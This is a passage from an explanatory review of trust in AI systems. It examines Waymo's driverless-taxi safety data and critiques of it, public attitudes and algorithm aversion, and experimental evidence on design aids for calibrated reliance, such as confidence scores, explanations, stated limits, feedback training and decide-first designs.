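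The decision theorists have the stronger argument here. Saying that someone over-relied means that she should have relied less, which requires a standard. If nobody can state what a good result would be, research describing how an AI influenced people can still be valuable, but "over-reliance" is the wrong word for what it finds. Benk and Sokol would rather judge the process, asking whether the person framed the decision around her own goals and chose a sensible strategy. They admit that this is difficult and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success. Judging the process would also require a standard for what makes a process good.

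But they are right that researchers are often tempted to make a large-world problem measurable by replacing it with a smaller one, and can then forget that they have done so. For example, a study might ask "Which path is shorter?", which has an answer, in place of "What should I do in this storm?", which may not.

Thinking in terms of contracts helps to separate the two. The hiker trusted the tool to identify the shorter path, it did, and her trust in that contract was well calibrated. Her error, if she made one, was to assume that the shorter path was also the safer one. So trust can be calibrated for part of a decision even when it can't be for the whole. Calibration requires a stated contract, a way to check enough cases, and a standard that the system does not shift. The checks don't have to settle every individual case. A doctor may never learn whether a particular patient would have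 recovered without a treatment, but a trial with thousands of patients can show how often advice to give the treatment helps.

The sepsis tool meets these conditions fairly well if the hospital settles on a definition of sepsis and keeps to it. Advice on personal and moral questions mostly does not, because such questions may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother over their late mother's house can check what it tells her about inheritance law, and her trust in it on that subject can be too high or too low. But nobody can score its advice on whether she should forgive him.

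## Why a trustworthy system may not be trusted

A system can have a good safety record and still frighten most of the people who might use it. Driverless taxis are probably the best-documented case. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, and pollsters regularly ask Americans how they feel about driverless cars.

### Waymo's record

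By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes, regardless of fault, average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Compared with that estimate, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone (about 183 against 1,024) and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3 against 58). It makes no separate claim about deaths because that would take many more miles of driving.

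Waymo's researchers have also published their method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The largest reduction, 96 per cent, was in crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has since done its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the companies' written accounts of each crash from 2021 to 2024 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried neither expensive sensors nor a well-known company's name. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed or might have passed this test, or 1.28 per million miles. This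 rate was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas.

| | Waymo's latest data | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | 271.3 million | 56.7 million | 50 million |
| **Who did the analysis** | Waymo | Waymo | IIHS, using Waymo's mileage |
| **Crashes the police would hear of** | not a headline figure | not a headline figure | 68% fewer |
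| **Crashes with any injury** | 82% fewer | 96% fewer at intersections | 81% fewer |
| **Crashes with serious injury or death** | 95% fewer | 85% fewer | too few to compare |

Austin was an exception in the IIHS study, with a crash rate 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The car news site Carscoops put this in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*. But the Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and its own data show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. San Francisco, where the IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent, is a more serious exception. This may be partly because the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

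### Objections to the comparison

The result depends heavily on which crashes count. For most of this period Waymo had to report almost any physical contact, and 41 per cent of the collisions it has reported changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. More than half of human drivers' crashes, by contrast, are never reported to the police. Counting all 372 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars on public roads in the IIHS sample would therefore give a misleading rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human figure. Two people could in good faith draw opposite conclusions from the same reports.

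The count of 64 crashes may also be too low. Across all companies, police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars and all of these police-involved crashes should be counted, the total rises to about 113 and Waymo's advantage falls from 68 to 44 per cent.

The human benchmarks differ even more. Waymo assumes that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. Waymo's is higher partly because it adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes, and partly because it gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. The IIHS did neither, but it also counted fewer of Waymo's own injury crashes (0.28 per million miles, against 0.67 in the company's data), so the two reductions are almost equal. A sceptic could compare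 Waymo's higher count of its own crashes with the lower human benchmark and still get a large reduction, of 55 per cent. This comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that the human benchmark leaves out.

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right standard. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than this does not by itself make a car "safe". The average also includes people in old cars. To account for this, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models, and 92 per cent fewer than human drivers overall. There is no equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

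Driverless taxis also often travel with no passengers to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated how much this lowers the injury rate for driverless cars from all companies. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars carrying passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, though, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

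Finally, the figures cover only some driving conditions. They leave out motorways, the cities have hardly any snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Crash counts also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that hurts nobody. Turnbull (2026), in *Driverless cars can be unnerving, but what does Waymo's safety research say?*, mentions reports of Waymo cars in Atlanta passing stopped school buses, entering active crime scenes and stranding passengers in floodwater.

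Waymo is well ahead even in the least favourable of these calculations. It is reasonable to conclude that its cars meet a fairly specific contract, which is to crash less often and injure fewer people per mile than the average human driver on the city streets they serve. Other companies' cars may not meet it, and this can't be checked because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data.

### What the public thinks

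About a quarter of Americans would be comfortable riding in a driverless car. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 7 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, 16 per cent somewhat comfortable, and 71 per cent not too comfortable or not at all comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). A larger survey from the same months, reported in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, found that 25 per cent would be comfortable. Britain was the most nervous of the eight countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy.

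In a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, 61 per cent of Americans said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 13 per cent said they would trust one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier (*For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*). Most people had heard of driverless taxis, but 53 per cent said they would not hail one (F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*).

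None of these answers establishes undertrust, because people can feel uncomfortable in a car without overestimating how often it crashes. *Rise of the Machines* (USC Schaeffer Center, 2026) comes closer. It surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County about how safe they felt in different forms of transport, and it treated accidents and crime separately.

| Share who feel "safe" or "very safe" | From accidents or injuries | From harassment or crime |
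|---|---|---|
| **Private vehicle** | 27% | the highest of all |
| **Metro** | 23% | 6% |
| **Bus** | 19% | 12% |
| **Taxi service with a driver (Uber, Lyft)** | 12% | 17% |
| **Driverless taxi (Waymo)** | 9% | 23% |

Three times as many people feel safe from accidents in a private car as in a driverless taxi, although Waymo's data for Los Angeles show 65 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. This is the best evidence here that many people wrongly rank private cars as safer than driverless taxis. But the difference between how safe people feel in a Waymo and in an Uber or Lyft is small enough to be chance, so much of Waymo's low rating may come from people's unease about not driving themselves in Los Angeles. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people distrusted the technology or the human drivers around it.

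The second column shows that people's opinion of the same car depends on the contract. People rate driverless taxis better than taxis with drivers for safety from harassment. Nearly all of that difference comes from women, of whom 21 per cent feel safe in a driverless taxi and 13 per cent in one with a driver. We could not have seen this from a single question about trust in Waymo.

Willingness to use the service can also change independently of people's opinion of the company. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' impression of the brand worsened during 2026 while more of them would consider using it. The simplest explanation is that the service reached more cities, so more people could consider it. The two trends may also come from different people.

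### Errors that count for more than successes

*Algorithm aversion* is psychologists' term for people's reluctance to rely on a computer's judgment even when it is better than a person's. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five experiments on forecasting. In one task, participants had to use business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both, and some watched neither. Then they chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or on the person's.

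People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Like any forecaster, the model made mistakes, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistakes, possibly because they expected a person to learn from errors and a model to repeat them.

Later work suggests that this tendency has many exceptions. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most students followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. Little depended on the chatbot's answers, and it could give arguments for them, whereas the statistical model in the forecasting experiments gave only a number, which affected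 people's pay.

Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile such results in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies. They found that people tend to prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and don't think the task calls for attention to what is unique about them. People therefore like AI for detecting fraud but not for therapy. Most passengers probably don't need a taxi driver to understand them as individuals, so on this account their preference should depend mainly on whether they believe the machine drives better.

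What people see of its driving therefore matters. Participants in the forecasting experiments saw the model's good forecasts as well as its bad ones. The public gets a much more skewed sample, because a taxi that stops for a pedestrian doesn't make the news. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but nobody can identify the people who escaped injury. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, has complained about "overreactions caused by a single viral video" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Some of those reactions may be sensible responses to a very unrepresentative set of facts. If so, algorithm aversion adds to the problem but isn't its main cause.

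### Trust that falls faster than it rises

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He gave students 45 imaginary news stories about the management of a nuclear power plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The one piece of good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

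AAA's surveys show a similar pattern for driverless cars. The share of Americans who were afraid to ride in one rose from 55 to 68 per cent between 2022 and 2023 (Automotive Fleet (2023)), then fell more slowly, to 66 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025. But this is weaker support for Slovic than it looks, because no obvious disaster explains the jump. The best-known driverless taxi accident of 2023, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, happened in October, months after AAA published its figures.

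Some asymmetry is also rational. Suppose a San Francisco resident is unsure whether driverless taxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, as Waymo reports, or 3.77, its benchmark rate for human drivers. How much should one crash change her mind?

- A crash is 3.77 ÷ 0.67 = 5.6 times as likely at the worse rate, so it raises the odds of the worse rate by a factor of 5.6.
- A million miles without a crash raises the odds of the better rate by a factor of e to the power of (3.77 − 0.67), which is about 22.
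- Cancelling out one crash therefore takes ln(5.6) ÷ 3.1, or about 0.56 million miles without another.

One crash ought to outweigh thousands of uneventful journeys, so it is reasonable to react much more strongly to a crash than to a good ride. However, Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it covers 560,000 miles in about two days. If the resident updates her opinion after every crash but never counts the miles in between, she will end up trusting the cars far too little. The calculation assumes that she learns only about the overall crash rate from each crash. If a crash reveals a fault that nobody knew about, such as a failure to stop for school buses, it may deserve more weight.

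### Higher standards for machines than for people

Adkins also says that Americans have expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths a year (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Several experiments support the claim about what people expect of automated vehicles. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that many would not want to use self-driving cars unless the cars were far safer than human drivers. The researchers attribute this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

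The second cause is that drivers may think they are safer than the car, which requires no prejudice against machines. If a driver thinks she has half as many crashes as the average person, a car that has 30 per cent fewer than average will seem less safe to her than her own driving. But Waymo's cars appear to have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, so they would be less safe only than someone with under a fifth of the average crash rate. Some careful drivers may be that safe, but most people are not.

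Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) measured this extra demand by surveying 499 people for a paper also called *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them as readily. Waymo's figures imply that its cars are 5.6 times as safe on injury crashes, and the IIHS figures imply 5.3. For all police-reportable crashes, the IIHS ratio is only 3.2. Waymo therefore seems to have reached the tolerable level for injuries, at least if people in its cities have standards similar to the respondents'. However, half of the respondents wanted the traffic risk from self-driving cars to be about a hundred times lower than traffic risk is now, and no company is close to that.

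Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting until they were much safer. There are still good reasons to want some margin. The published figures could be too favourable, and human errors are mostly independent of each other, whereas a bad software update could affect every car in a fleet on the same day. An average over past miles is a poor guide to the risk of that kind of failure. These reasons justify asking for a car that is clearly better than a human driver, but it is harder to see how they could justify asking for one that is a hundred times better.

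### Little first-hand experience

Only 5 per cent of American adults have been in a driverless car according to Pew, or 7 per cent according to the survey by Batur and Pendyala. Bishop reports that 40 per cent of people with this experience would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else.

Much of this difference probably existed before anyone got into a car, since nervous people are less likely to order driverless taxis. Riders are also unrepresentative in other ways. Men are more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one, and people with graduate degrees are nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Even if riding caused the whole difference, giving everyone a ride would leave 60 per cent of people less than very comfortable. A study that offered free rides to randomly chosen people would test the effect of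 riding far better than these surveys do.

Experience is also a poor guide to whether the cars deserve trust. Suppose someone takes a five-mile ride every day. She could expect to be in an injury crash about once every 800 years at Waymo's rate, and about once every 145 years at the company's benchmark rate for human drivers, so she could not tell the two apart from her own rides. She can judge whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but a much more dangerous car might do both. Riding in a driverless taxi is therefore likely to raise her trust whether or not the taxi is safe. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, most of the extra trust would be unwarranted, even if it happened to bring her closer to the right level.

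The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that licensed drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis and private cars between 2019 and 2025, even as automated driving services spread. Over the same period, they became more comfortable with fully automated trains and underground railways, and increasingly trusted systems that assist drivers without replacing them.

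### Moral objections

Some people object to machines making certain decisions at all, however good the results. In nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants disliked machines making life-and-death choices in driving, law, medicine and war, largely because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. The aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well, but it was weaker when the machine only advised a human.

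This could explain opposition to driverless cars among people who see driving as full of moral choices. As a general explanation, it fits the survey evidence less well. Hundreds of lives also depend on an automated train, yet people have become more comfortable with automated trains. When the AAA Foundation asked drivers what worried them, the most common answer at every level of automation was that the system might malfunction, which is a doubt about performance.

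A survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, found that trust also depends on what is at stake: 54 per cent of consumers expressed high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31 per cent did for carrying children. The car is equally likely to crash on both trips. Parents may have the same opinion of the car in both cases but weigh it against a greater risk when a child is aboard, as in the model by Mayer and colleagues. They may also be thinking of problems other than crashes, such as the car leaving a child stranded.

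Other moral objections have nothing to do with how the car drives. Someone might refuse driverless taxis because they put drivers out of work, or because the cars film everyone they pass. She could accept every figure Waymo publishes and still refuse, and it would be a mistake to call her refusal undertrust.

### Doubts about the companies

People may also doubt that the companies behind AI will act in their interests. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Slightly more than half of the AI experts it surveyed said the same, so ignorance of the technology can't fully explain this lack of confidence.

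The history of driverless taxis gives some grounds for suspicion. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two companies' programmes. In the first, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The second was the Cruise accident of 2023. The Cruise case is a less clear example of errors outweighing successes than it looks, because another vehicle had hit the victim first and thrown her into the car's path, and the company's conduct afterwards caused much of the loss of confidence. The federal road safety agency later announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash. People who trusted Cruise less after that were judging its integrity on good evidence.

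The evidence on Waymo's safety also depends partly on operators' integrity, because they write the crash accounts that researchers read, and some redact part or all of the text. Jang had a language model read these accounts and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified only 7 of these from the companies' descriptions, and Jang concludes that it had picked up the companies' framing. The model may also have misread some accounts, but checking operators' accounts against physical data where possible would still be sensible. When Jang used the contact data instead, driverless cars were still far less likely than human drivers to be the rear vehicle in a rear-end crash.

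Distrust of a company does not always stop people from using its product, as YouGov's figures for Waymo suggest. It probably has more effect on how they interpret new information. A resident who thinks well of Waymo may see the figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes as a reason to ride. Someone who thinks the company would hide bad news has reason to discount that figure, and would have reason to discount even a perfect safety record, because she does not believe the source.

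### Undertrust or reasonable caution

A person undertrusts driverless taxis if she thinks they crash more often than they do. Someone else may be right about the crash rate and object to the taxis for another reason. The surveys don't separate these two cases, and at least three of the other objections are reasonable.

One reason people may not trust a trustworthy system is that they lose control. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, 74 per cent of Americans wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. Taking over at the wrong moment could make them less safe, but people value control for its own sake, and they accept imperfect machines more readily when they have some. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to the original work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more willing to use an imperfect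 forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

People may also distrust a trustworthy automated car because they don't know who would pay after a crash. A cyclist hit by a human driver knows whom to hold responsible, but if the car is automated, it could be the owner, the manufacturer, the software developer or someone giving the car remote assistance. This worry applies less to Waymo, which develops the driving system and runs the service, than to a privately owned car with another company's software. Still, Waymo does not publish who was at fault in its crashes, because it considers fault a legal question, so an injured person can't look up how often the company has been to blame.

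The third objection is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to take the risk. Only 22 per cent of Americans would be comfortable walking or cycling near an automated vehicle. As many people want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport as want manual control. Such a community role resembles the citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students.

The best reply is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that Waymo's cars seem to be safer for them. The company reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, than would be expected from human drivers. These figures are more informative than those of the IIHS because they cover more miles. The IIHS had only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes in its data, and three was slightly more than the number expected from human drivers.

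But the reply does not fully answer the objection. Most adults drive, so they impose risks on each other and share the benefits, under traffic laws that they can vote to change. A company that sends driverless taxis through a neighbourhood collects the fares, while residents who never use the service share the remaining risk. Those residents can fairly ask for a say in where the cars operate and who investigates when something goes wrong, even if the cars make their street safer overall.

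A survey would have to ask several questions to tell undertrust from caution: how often people think driverless taxis injure someone compared with human drivers, whether they would ride in one, and whether they want them on their street. A parent in Atlanta might correctly answer "much less often" to the first question and still not want the taxis on her street, because she has heard that some failed to stop for school buses. More crash statistics would not change her answer, but a demonstration that the cars now stop for them might.

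## Helping users decide when to rely on a system

A doctor who reads scans with an AI system has to decide with every scan whether to accept its answer, whereas a passenger decides only once whether to get into a driverless taxi. Designers have tried to help the doctor decide by displaying the system's confidence, explaining its answer, describing its limits, or having her commit to an opinion before she sees the advice. An aid succeeds if she follows more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, but many aids achieve only one of the two.

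### Confidence scores

A system can show its user a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. If the scores are accurate, the model is right in about 90 of every 100 cases that it scores at 90 per cent. The user could then follow the model when the score is high and use her own judgment when it is low.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this idea early on in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. In their first experiment, 72 online workers used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Earlier studies had often used an AI system far better than the participants, so people did best by accepting everything it suggested. To avoid this, the researchers gave participants training and statistics to bring them up to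 about the model's level. Some participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

The confidence scores improved trust calibration. People trusted the model more when its confidence was high than when it was low, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. But their decisions did not improve accordingly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improvement depends on whether the person has enough knowledge that the model lacks.

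Suppose a model is right in 60 of the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest. A user who finds the same cases difficult, and would also get 60 right, gains nothing by deciding them herself. If she has other information and would get 75 right, low confidence scores that prompt her to use her own judgment lead to 15 more right answers. The researchers tried to give some participants such an advantage by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from the model. But this lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent, so the extra information probably helped participants little.

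Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence scores matched how often it was right, but some models' scores do not. Suppose another model displays 90 per cent confidence in 100 cases but is right in only 60 of them. A doctor who would get 75 right on her own would get 15 fewer right if she believed the scores and deferred to the model. Inaccurate scores do more harm when her trust follows them more closely. A hospital should therefore compare the scores with outcomes among its own patients before displaying them.

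Users should be especially wary of a model's confidence score when a case is unlike the model's training data. Some designers add a second score to warn of this. The skin cancer tool in Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, has a reliability score that measures how similar an image is to the training data. One image scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability, so a user who looked only at the melanoma score would be far too sure of the result.

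### Words, ranges and highlighting

Language models can express uncertainty in the answer itself. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped people estimate its accuracy and tell its right answers from wrong ones. Few other aids have direct evidence of the second benefit. However, this evidence comes from selecting suitable responses after an experiment, and a chatbot that adjusts its own wording might do less well.

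The phrasing of doubt may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, examined how expressions of doubt affect reliance and trust. According to the blog post *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (tianpan.co, 2026), people respond more to doubt expressed in the first person than to impersonal doubt. The post also describes an experiment in which trust and performance peaked at a medium level of expressed uncertainty, regardless of the model's accuracy. If that result holds up, a company could raise trust by adjusting the tone of every answer, which wouldn't help users decide which answers to rely on.

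Most of this research takes place in a single sitting. *Missing Pieces* (Chen and Sadeh, 2024) studied 51 gig drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash, who spent up to seven days using a tool that recommended working hours and estimated the earnings. One group saw only average estimates. Another also saw a low and a high figure. A third saw the same ranges with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average rather than what "you" would earn.

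Ranges raised trust at first. Before drivers had tried the tool on the road, their mean trust was 4.18 out of 5 with ranges, 3.34 with averages alone, and 3.37 with ranges and cautious wording. Drivers could use a range to plan. One driver treated the average as his own minimum because he always earned more. The cautious wording seems to have cancelled the gain in trust without conveying the caution, since one driver who saw it still could not believe that anyone would work for four or five dollars an hour.

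The groups had only 12 to 14 members, and the advantage of ranges over averages was not statistically significant in the following week. Drivers who saw the cautious wording were also the most likely to finish the study (11 of 12, against 7 of 12 with ranges alone), so the wording hardly discouraged them. Most importantly, higher trust was not necessarily better, and Chen and Sadeh did not establish which group's trust came closest to the level the tool warranted.

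An interface can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that the level of detail of these marks affects how people check the answer. In *More is not better* (2026, cited by Benk and Sokol), Victor Ojewale and colleagues studied visual uncertainty cues in decisions made with language models and described trust calibration as fragile.

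Users may prefer answers that leave out doubtful content to answers that mark it. In an experiment with 148 people, *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found that removing less factual content or making it vague led to higher trust than highlighting it, and people thought no worse of the answers. The higher trust is deserved if the error-detection software works well, because the remaining text is more accurate. If the software misses an error, the reader sees no sign that anything in the answer was in doubt.

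### Explanations

An explanation of a single prediction often lists how much each attribute contributed to it. Researchers hoped these lists would make users wary of weak predictions, where no attribute would stand out. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their second experiment and found no perceivable effect on trust calibration. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people who saw explanations were no more confident than people who saw only the AI's prediction.

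Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. Zhang and colleagues re-examined Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which several kinds of explanation had improved people's decisions. Every kind had made people accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones. Decisions improved because the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, while people on their own were right only 51 per cent of the time.

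An explanation is more useful if it lets someone check the answer with less effort than working it out themselves. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) cites research in which people did not engage with explanations more complex than the task itself. If a sepsis alert names a sudden fall in blood pressure, a nurse can measure the pressure again and may find that the first reading was wrong. A list of forty numerical weights would give her very little to check.

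### Stating the system's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether people judge a system better after learning where it fails. They had 418 people in the UK each judge 15 of the skin cancer tool's predictions. The first group saw no examples beforehand. The second saw confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same patch of skin could greatly change the prediction.

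Only the fifth group differed from the group with no examples in how closely its trust and estimates of accuracy matched the tool's real performance. For trust in individual predictions, this difference was significant with three of the six measures of performance, and for estimated accuracy with four. A general trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference. The researchers found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

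Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between trust and the tool's performance, but only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust itself. This difference weakens their conclusion, because the tool did better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same trust rating throughout.

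Information about a system's reliability can also correct undertrust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, in which participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. To help a user decide about a single case, a statement of limits probably has to describe something the user can recognise. A patient who reads that a system is "unreliable for blurred photographs" can take a sharper one, whereas a warning that it "may make mistakes" applies to every answer and so doesn't help the patient decide which ones to rely on.

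### Training with feedback

The participants who judged skin cancer predictions never learned which ones were right, so they had little chance to improve. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on which answers were right made students' reliance on a chatbot reflect its accuracy.

Training can improve discrimination only if it includes enough of the cases in which the system fails. Carla, the doctor in an earlier example, followed the AI in the wrong cases because she did not know that metal implants make it unreliable. If one scan in ten shows an implant, 15 randomly chosen practice scans will contain only one or two, which is too few to learn from. A trainer could instead choose 15 implant scans on which Carla and the AI disagree. The AI was right in only 2 of 10 such disagreements, so it would be right on about three of the 15, and Carla would almost certainly notice the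 pattern.

The order of the cases may also matter. Three of the seven gig drivers whom Chen and Sadeh interviewed said that their first day or two with the tool influenced whether they followed it afterwards. An unlucky start could therefore leave a trainee with a poor opinion of a good system. Training can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues warn that updates can lead people to accept or reject advice at the wrong times, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

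### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make users think for themselves first. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick, intuitive thinking at the moment of decision. In a decide-first design, a doctor records her own diagnosis before the system displays its answer. If the two differ, she notices and can weigh her own reasons against the system's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve joint performance, even when the system also gave explanations.

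Deciding first does not prevent over-reliance, however. Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer four difficult questions before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Two were logic questions from a law school admission test, and two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. When ordinary advice was wrong and contradicted participants' first answers, they still adopted it 56 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right only 36 per cent of the time, so many of them probably had little confidence in their own reasoning. The experiment cannot show how much worse participants would have done without answering first, because all of them did so.

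A decide-first design also takes time and requires a user who can judge the case. It suits a radiologist who would examine the scan anyway, but not a nurse responding to sepsis alerts, because the hospital bought the tool to monitor patients she has no time to assess.

### Relying less on right advice as well as wrong

Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice with three aids. One was a fixed disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information. Another highlighted words in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. On the logic questions, when the advice differed from their first answer, participants followed it this often:

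| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary advice** | 66% | 56% |
| **With a disclaimer** | 71% | 44% |
| **With uncertain words highlighted** | 52% | 38% |
| **With the answer left out** | 58% | 37% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance. The trade-off was clearer in the jar task, where some people apparently ignored the advice rather than do the last step of the calculation themselves. When they had to do that step, the share who moved at all towards advice that was better than their own estimate fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share who moved towards worse advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent.

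The value of such an aid depends on how often the system is right. Suppose highlighting has the same effects in 100 disagreements over yes-or-no questions, lowering reliance on right advice by 14 percentage points and on wrong advice by 18.

- If the AI is right in 50 of them, users reject 7 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones, a net gain of 2.
- If it is right in 80, they reject about 11 more right answers and about 4 more wrong ones, a net loss of 7 or 8.
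- The gains and losses are equal when the AI is right in about 56.

These figures give both mistakes equal weight. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, highlighting is worthwhile until the AI is right in about 87 of the 100. So an aid that makes people generally more cautious can be sensible where errors are dangerous, but it becomes harder to justify as systems improve.

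The one-sentence disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, but this result is fragile. The disclaimer did not have this effect in the jar task, and it did not significantly improve final accuracy on the logic questions. The researchers made 36 such comparisons across both tasks, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. Participants also saw the disclaimer at most four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore it.

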